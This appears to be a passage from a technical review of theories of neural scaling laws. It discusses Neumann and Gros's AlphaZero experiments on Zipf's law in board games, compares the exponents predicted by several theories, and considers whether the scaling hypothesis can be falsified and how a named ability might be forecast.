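Researchers cannot directly count how often a language model uses a quantum, but in a board game they can at least count how often each position occurs. Neumann and Gros (2024) did this in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* for AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. They used networks of many sizes on Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers.

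In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of a position was proportional to its rank raised to a power between −0.8 and −1.0. Branching explains most of this relationship. If every turn offers ten equally likely moves that lead to different positions, there are ten positions after one move, each reached in a tenth of games, and 100 after two moves, each reached in a hundredth. Frequency is then roughly inversely proportional to rank. Random play produced a similar curve, so the pattern does not depend on strategy.

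In Connect Four, the networks judged common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though common positions tend to come early in the game and take a conventional solver much longer to evaluate. This is good evidence that frequency can matter more than difficulty.

However, the loss rose smoothly from common to rare positions, whereas the simplest theory of quanta implies a step from low loss on everything the network has learned to high loss on the rest. Neumann and Gros say this is because positions are not independent quanta, since understanding one position helps with similar ones. The measured frequencies also correspond to an α between −0.2 and 0, but the theory requires a positive α. Positions are therefore at best a rough substitute for quanta.

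Neumann and Gros also varied how randomly the trained networks chose their moves. This changed both the exponent for the frequencies of rare positions and the exponent that relates playing strength to network size. The two exponents changed together, as one would expect if frequencies affect scaling, but their relation was not the straight line that the theory of quanta implies. The comparison is rough at the least random settings, where a few popular games supplied 75% to 90% of the positions.

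In Oware and checkers, larger networks played better up to a certain size and worse beyond it. Both games remove pieces from the board, which leads many different games to the same few final positions and makes endgame positions unusually common. In Oware, the share of endgame positions jumps from zero to more than 80% beyond a certain frequency rank. The larger networks evaluated these endgame positions more accurately and openings less accurately. Openings matter more for winning, because AlphaZero's search can find good moves in a simple endgame with little help from the network.

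These results support the theory of quanta in one respect, since the extra capacity went to common positions even though they were unimportant for winning. But the theory also holds that a larger network keeps what a smaller one has learned. The largest Oware network improved on openings early in training and later got worse at them, while its average loss continued to fall. Neumann and Gros suggest this happened because the correct judgement of an opening changes as the players improve, while the result of an ending hardly changes. Language models pretrained on a fixed body of text have no such changing target, so they need not fail in this way. The explanation is incomplete, because leaving late positions out of training did not solve the problem.

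### Where the predictions differ

The table compares the theories' predictions for the exponents and for the learning curve of a single skill.

| Theory | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data | Progress on one skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta | α | α/(α+1) | sudden |
| Smooth function on a surface | 4/d | 4/d | gradual |
| Kernels | s | s | gradual |
| Brill, at the threshold | 1, or 0.39 if only width counts | 0.5 | gradual once it starts |
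| Semantic landscape | almost any value | μ | sudden when a path opens |
| Strong superposition | about 0.39 | no prediction | gradual |
| Language statistics | no prediction | a/(2b) | starts later for distant context |

Comparing the two exponents could in principle distinguish the quanta theory from theories that predict equal exponents. The original Chinchilla fit favours quanta, but Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the same experiments is compatible with equal exponents, so the answer depends on which analysis is right. The superposition and language-statistics theories together could fit either result, since each covers only one of the exponents.

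Abrupt learning is evidence against a purely smooth theory, but not specifically for quanta, because Gokhale's model allows it too. The Pythia models' mixture of sudden and gradual learning curves doesn't decide between the two theories either. The gradual curves could come from several small quanta affecting the same token, and the sudden ones from an occasional threshold in an otherwise smooth process.

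The order of learning is no more decisive at present. Common skills come first in the theory of quanta, large clusters in Brill's model, and components with large eigenvalues in kernel theories. When a skill is common, all three can predict that a network learns it early. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory suggests a better test, because in it distance matters as well. Suppose two rules are equally common in a training text, and one connects neighbouring words while the other connects words 100 tokens apart. The simplest theory of quanta implies that a network learns both at the same time, whereas the theory based on language statistics implies that the distant rule takes much more text. (The version by Minniti and colleagues, in which quanta differ in difficulty, could accommodate either result.)

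### Forecasts of named abilities

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two claims about larger models. The weak scaling hypothesis is that test loss falls as a power law in the amount of computing used. This is easy to falsify, since the loss might stop falling, but they consider it uninteresting on its own. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge as loss falls, which is why people care about loss. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can falsify it in its present form, because it does not specify which abilities will emerge or when. If an expected ability fails to appear, supporters of the hypothesis can always say that the ability requires a larger model.

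Part of the difficulty comes from their definition of emergence, which requires an ability to be unpredictable as well as to appear sharply. By that definition, as by Wei and colleagues', an ability that someone forecast correctly would not count as emergent. But the objection holds under other definitions too, because a theory that explains every ability after it appears and predicts none beforehand has not passed a test.

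Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their predictions and methods in advance and use several kinds of score. They also doubt that tests designed for people measure the same abilities in machines. Human intelligence tests are useful because people's results on different tasks correlate, but they may not in a language model. A forecast should therefore specify the behaviour that would count as success, not just a broad label such as "reasoning".

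Arora and Goyal's theorem can't forecast when a model will acquire a particular ability. It may guarantee competence on at least 80% of pairs of skills, but it does not identify the pairs. Theories based on function approximation and superposition predict only average loss. The theory of quanta comes closest, because it relates when a model acquires an ability to how often that ability helps with prediction. Suppose that smaller models needed about 1,000 examples to learn abilities of a certain kind, and that a new ability of that kind would help with one token in 100 million. A larger model should then acquire it after about 100 billion tokens. Researchers could publish that figure, the test and a margin of error before training begins. To make the forecast credible, they would also have to check that the ability does not depend on a rarer one.

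There seems to be no published forecast of this kind for a language model. Michaud and colleagues proposed the method but did not use it to predict a named ability. Nam and colleagues predicted when networks would learn five parity problems, but they had set the problems' frequencies themselves. The nearest equivalent for language models is Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads form, which gives a definite prediction for a new training run but does not account for how often the ability is useful.
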